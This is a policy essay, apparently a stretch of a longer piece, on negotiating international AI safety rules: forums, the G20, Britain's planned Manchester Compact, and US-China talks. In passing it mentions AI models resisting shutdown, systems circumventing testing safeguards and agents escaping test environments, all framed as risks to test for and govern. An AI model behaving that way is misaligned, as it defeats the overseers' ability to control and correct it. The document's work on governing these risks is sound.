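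Building trust on AI safety itself would be more useful. Amodei told the Security Council that countries should begin with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then develop ways to check each other's promises. American and Chinese experts could also run the same loss-of-control tests on a model that both can examine. If the model resisted being shut down in front of both teams, it would be harder for Trump's advisers to dismiss the result as a company's marketing and for Chinese officials to call it a pretext for containment. If it did not, officials who worry about loss of control would have some reason to lower their estimates of the risk.

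## Choosing where to negotiate and who takes part

The United States and China could trade chip licences for safety duties without involving other countries. Cooper wanted a wider group of leading AI countries to agree, as Burnham does now. Governments already have several forums where they could try to negotiate such an agreement.

| Route | Members | How it decides | Results on AI | Who can block it |
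|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China deal that others join | Two at first | Both governments agree | 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons; 2026 dialogue and incident channel | Either government |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | General principles in 2019 and 2026 | Any member |
| United Nations | 193 countries | Votes in the General Assembly; five countries have a veto in the Security Council | Scientific panel; Global Dialogue | No single country in the Assembly; any of the five in the Council |
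| World AI Cooperation Organization | Countries that accept China's invitation | Left open in the 2025 proposal | A proposal | Probably China, as founder and host |
| Network of AI security institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Members agree on joint work and may stay out of it | Three joint tests; guidance for evaluators | Developers, by refusing access |
| Coalition of willing countries | 26 countries by late September 2026 | Each government decides whether to sign | A call for mandatory testing | Nobody, but it binds nobody outside |

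### What each forum can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where countries exchange views. Neither can make rules. The United States cannot block Assembly resolutions, but it can ignore them. The Security Council can bind countries, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn of "hollowness" in new mechanisms such as the panel. Governments could reduce that risk by agreeing to answer the panel's findings in writing at each Dialogue.

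China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. He left the rules to later talks with countries that wanted to join. The organization might attract developing countries that want help building their own AI, but the Trump administration is very unlikely to join a body that China leads. A US-led coalition was proposed at the G7 summit in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, and Canada supported it. Chan and Alden warn that competing G7-led and China-led systems could split technical standards. Each system would also leave out either the United States or China, the two countries whose developers matter most.

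The network of institutes has done the most detailed work, because its members can run tests without waiting for their leaders to agree. But it is weaker than its membership suggests. Rachovitsa points out in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that the United States did not take part in the second and third joint tests. China does not belong to the network.

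The coalition formed around a statement led by Norway and Finland in September. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) begins with recent cases of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards". The signatories want AI systems to undergo mandatory tests before release, outside experts to have enough access to judge the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also suggest a new international body to set standards, check compliance and call states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

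Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, along with the European Commission, had signed the call for control of frontier AI by 22 September. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Three days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) put the number of countries at 26. These governments could make tests mandatory at home without waiting for anyone else, and the EU's members already have such a law.

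### What the G20 has agreed

The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Britain will chair it in 2027. Its members account for 85 per cent of the world economy and two-thirds of the world's population, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). At the last G20 summit in Britain, in 2009, leaders pledged $1.1 trillion to help the world economy through the financial crisis, according to the same announcement. That precedent is encouraging about the forum, but it fits poorly with Cooper's argument for agreement before a disaster, because the leaders acted after the crash.

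*The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2025) found a consistently cooperative approach to AI in nine years of G20 documents, whoever held the presidency. This is evidence that rivals can keep talking, although it is easier to cooperate on a text that requires little of anyone.

The newest text is from 2 September 2026, when G20 innovation ministers met in North Carolina under the American presidency. In their statement, the ministers (G20, 2026) asked each government to write its own policies and to "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, though they left room for international discussions. The same sentence appears in the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). The rest of the statement mostly covers investment, skills, public services and trade. The ministers affirmed that consumers will decide which AI models best meet their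 needs, and they did not mention frontier models, loss of control or incident reporting.

All members, including Britain and China, accepted this wording. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) quoted the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying it had taken "an enormous amount of work". American officials can now quote the sentence about sovereignty against any plan for an international inspectorate. That sentence is less of an obstacle to an agreement that each government enforces on its own companies, which is the only kind Trump seems likely to consider.

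A drafter can also use two other passages. The ministers encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI", which could cover shared methods for testing models. They also wanted any new regulation to focus on novel problems that existing rules cannot address. An AI agent breaking out of its test environment is a good example.

Consensus gives every member a veto, but members have issued texts without one member's full support. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that, at the time of the September meeting, China agreed to only part of a separate statement by finance ministers because it objected to language on trade imbalances and debt. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* describes how leaders meeting in Johannesburg in 2025 went ahead without the United States and adopted a declaration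 with passages on AI. Britain could therefore publish a text that most members support, but without the United States it would not cover the companies that build most frontier models.

### Burnham's plan

Burnham gave his first speech to the UN General Assembly as prime minister on 22 September. He said Britain would be an "honest broker" and use its G20 presidency to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. In support, he cited Britain's alliance with the United States, its ties with the EU, its work with China, India and Brazil, and its seats on the Security Council and in the Commonwealth. Trump had rejected global control of AI from the same stage a few hours earlier.

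Critics at home asked why Burnham had not signed the call from Norway and Finland. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, called its signatories Britain's "natural allies". He thought Britain should sign and then offer to broker an agreement with Washington on how to apply the call. Burnham replied that his G20 plan would bring together other countries' initiatives, including Norway's.

Some follow-up came on 12 November, when the British and Norwegian AI ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They committed to explore how their initiatives could reinforce each other and how their testing bodies could share good practice. The statement creates no legal obligations. Its stated goal is "more complementary and interoperable" governance, meaning rules that differ but work together. That goal is more modest than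 Burnham's single set of standards, and more realistic, since the EU, California and China already have different rules.

On 30 November Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact and set out four guardrails for it. Leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. That leaves a year for negotiation, which is short for diplomacy, yet AI developers released several generations of frontier models in 2026 alone. Barker (2026) wrote in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham wants major safeguards before the summit, but thought the timetable could change dramatically. That doubt is fair, since Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, just before Burnham took office, that AI was not a priority for him. Burnham has since given his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table.

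The government has also decided to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). One reason may be that it has not settled what the law would contain. In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

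Waiting leaves Britain's AI Security Institute dependent on companies' goodwill. *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, an AJ Bell article, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Officials have threatened to legislate if developers don't let Britain see new models. A short law requiring access would strengthen the institute and give other governments a working example to copy, whatever happened in Manchester.

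The US position is the main reason to doubt the plan. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* reported that the US wants the group to create nothing to govern AI. If the US keeps to this, the most that all members could accept in Manchester is probably a voluntary text, perhaps with an annex on testing that some of them sign. Krasodomski thinks Britain can still lead on guardrails against loss of control if it persuades both the US and China to take part. A British annex signed by only one of them would not meet that condition.

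### Is Britain an honest broker?

Britain's best qualification is its AI institute. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) credit the institute with making Britain "one of the world's deepest reserves of AI expertise". They estimate that an industry of more than 12,500 people who check AI systems has grown up around it. The institute has also organised the *International AI Safety Report*, with an advisory panel that more than 30 governments nominated. Britain is one of the few governments that could give an informed opinion if Washington and Beijing disagreed about what a test result meant.

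Britain has also stayed in contact with Beijing. It invited China to the Bletchley Park summit despite some objections at home. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) called AI safety one of the few opportunities for the two countries to cooperate.

The evidence against Britain's neutrality is strong. In Paris in 2025, it joined the United States in refusing to sign a statement that China had signed. Rachovitsa sees this as part of a wider shift in which Britain aligned its policy with American priorities, dropped "safety" from its institute's name and concentrated on security. Part of this criticism is out of date, since the institute's letter to Burnham in November was largely about losing control of AI, but Chinese officials would still find few signs that Britain acts independently of the United States.

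The UN speech gave another reason for doubt. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham not only offered to act as a broker but also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect Britain's critical infrastructure. He gave no details. Beijing could reasonably wonder whether anything it told British testers would reach American military planners.

Jones pointed out that Britain's special access to American models is partly why its government wants to stay in step with Washington. That access therefore makes Britain useful as a broker but less independent. Britain also has little of its own to bargain with. Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned, and Cavanaugh and Singer write that a few American and Chinese companies dominate advanced AI. They suggest that Britain develop specialised strengths, such as chips and scientific AI, so that it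 has something to offer both countries in return for their models.

A broker can be useful without being neutral. In 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that each side in the test ban talks could have a fixed number of inspections a year. Britain was an American ally with its own nuclear weapons, but both superpowers took up the idea, though they then failed to agree on the number. In AI talks, Britain could similarly offer definitions, test methods and draft clauses that neither superpower would accept from the other.

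Calling Britain an "honest broker" overstates its neutrality. It would be more credible in that role if it kept the staff who handle Chinese test results separate from the defence partnership and shared the chair with a more neutral country. Singapore is a good candidate because it belongs to the institutes' network, signed the September call, and has close ties with both Washington and Beijing without being a treaty ally of either.

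### Two powers or many

The main argument for starting with two powers is that every extra member with a veto is another chance to fail. Suppose Washington and Beijing each have a 60 per cent chance of accepting a clause, and each of the G20's other 19 members has a 95 per cent chance. If they all decide independently, the chances of agreement are:

Two powers: 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent

All 21 members: 0.36 × 0.95^19 ≈ 14 per cent

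In reality, many governments would follow once the two powers had agreed, so the second figure should be higher, but it can never exceed the first. Adding countries cannot make up for a missing superpower unless the others give up on consensus and go ahead without that superpower.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows both the strength and the weakness of this approach. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967. Other countries then pressed for changes. They won a promise of disarmament talks but no deadline, and those that joined last had the least influence over the text.

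A US-China deal on AI could repeat this. The two governments might protect themselves against escaped models and say nothing about incidents in third countries. They might also restrict open-weight models that poorer countries rely on, while keeping their own closed models.

Starting with many countries is slower, but it can change what the United States and China are willing to accept. Other governments can work out test methods, definitions and costs before they are ready to negotiate, which leaves the two countries less to argue about. Chatham House also warns that governments and companies that have not prepared could be "locked out" of whatever order follows a crisis.

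The sensible course is to do both and divide the work. The United States and China would settle the few duties that depend on trust between them, such as warnings and the ability to halt a model. The institutes would develop the tests, and the G20 or the UN would open the finished text to everyone else. To avoid the problem with the 1967 drafts, the two powers should publish their draft while other countries can still change it.

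### What countries without frontier developers can do

Uppsala University (2026) describes an unpleasant choice for mid-sized economies. They can adopt foreign AI and depend on whichever governments control it, or they can limit their use of it and risk falling behind economically and militarily. The danger of such dependence became much more concrete in June, when the American government effectively took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. Manthorpe reported that this caused a "major panic" among people outside the United States who think about AI policy.

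These countries therefore want reliable access, and an agreement could offer it. If a government tested models to the common standard and kept them secure, developer countries would promise not to cut off its access without notice and a stated reason. Washington would resist giving up a means of pressure. But it might accept the promise with exceptions for emergencies, because American companies lose customers when foreigners fear a sudden cut-off.

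In return, countries without frontier developers could test models in their own languages, provide inspectors acceptable to both superpowers, host a neutral data centre for checking claims about training, or share incident reports. An AI agent that escapes from an American company may well enter a Brazilian or Kenyan network first, and Washington and Beijing would learn about it sooner if those countries belonged to the warning system.

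They can also withhold access to their markets, technology and land. Their strongest leverage is probably their markets, especially the EU's, because a company that wants European customers has to follow European rules. The Netherlands, which signed the September call, is home to the only supplier of the most advanced chipmaking machines. But blocking sales to Taiwan or the United States over AI safety would hurt Dutch allies and invite retaliation, so the threat is not very believable. Governments can also refuse permits for data centres, although a developer can often build in another country.

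Many poorer countries have none of these means. The Next Web observed that countries that neither build models nor regulate them effectively would gain the most from international standards but are the least able to insist on them. They do have votes at the UN, which gives China a good reason to seek their support.

Uppsala University proposes a third option, in which mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models together. This would give them more influence in negotiations, but it would also add another competitor to the race, with its own reasons to resist limits. The partners could reduce that risk by accepting mandatory tests and outside audits from the start, which would also let them show Washington and Beijing how burdensome those rules are in practice.

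Any of this would require mid-sized countries to act together. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that these countries increasingly see the need for cooperation, and urges Britain to help. Britain's decision not to sign the September call makes that harder, because Britain asked its closest partners to join its plan without joining theirs.

### How to tell a working process from a declaration

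A negotiating process that works leads to decisions that someone would have preferred to avoid, such as a developer delaying a release or a government admitting that a model from its own country failed a test. Communiqués and lists of signatories are poor evidence that the process works, because a country can sign without changing anything.

By this measure, President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety is still only a declaration. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are among the companies that have promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA objects that the call lacks enforcement. An outsider could check whether that has changed by asking who has tried to shut down a signatory's model and what happened. The institutes' network does better because it has published results, in which the best AI agent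 failed more than half its tasks, and its members disclosed how often their automated judges were wrong.

The first evidence about the Manchester Compact should come from the more detailed standards that Britain's institute is due to publish before the Miami summit in mid-December. If they contain tests and pass levels, other governments will have something to accept or reject. By spring, Britain should be able to name the American and Chinese officials working on the text, who should include people who test models as well as diplomats. By summer, the countries involved could have run a joint test and published the result.

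Successive drafts will also show whether the negotiation is serious. In a serious negotiation, the negotiators replace "quick" incident reporting with a deadline in hours, and some governments object because they can see what the clause would require of them. If the draft still has no numbers in September 2027 and nobody is complaining, the leaders will probably sign it in Manchester, and AI companies will carry on as before.
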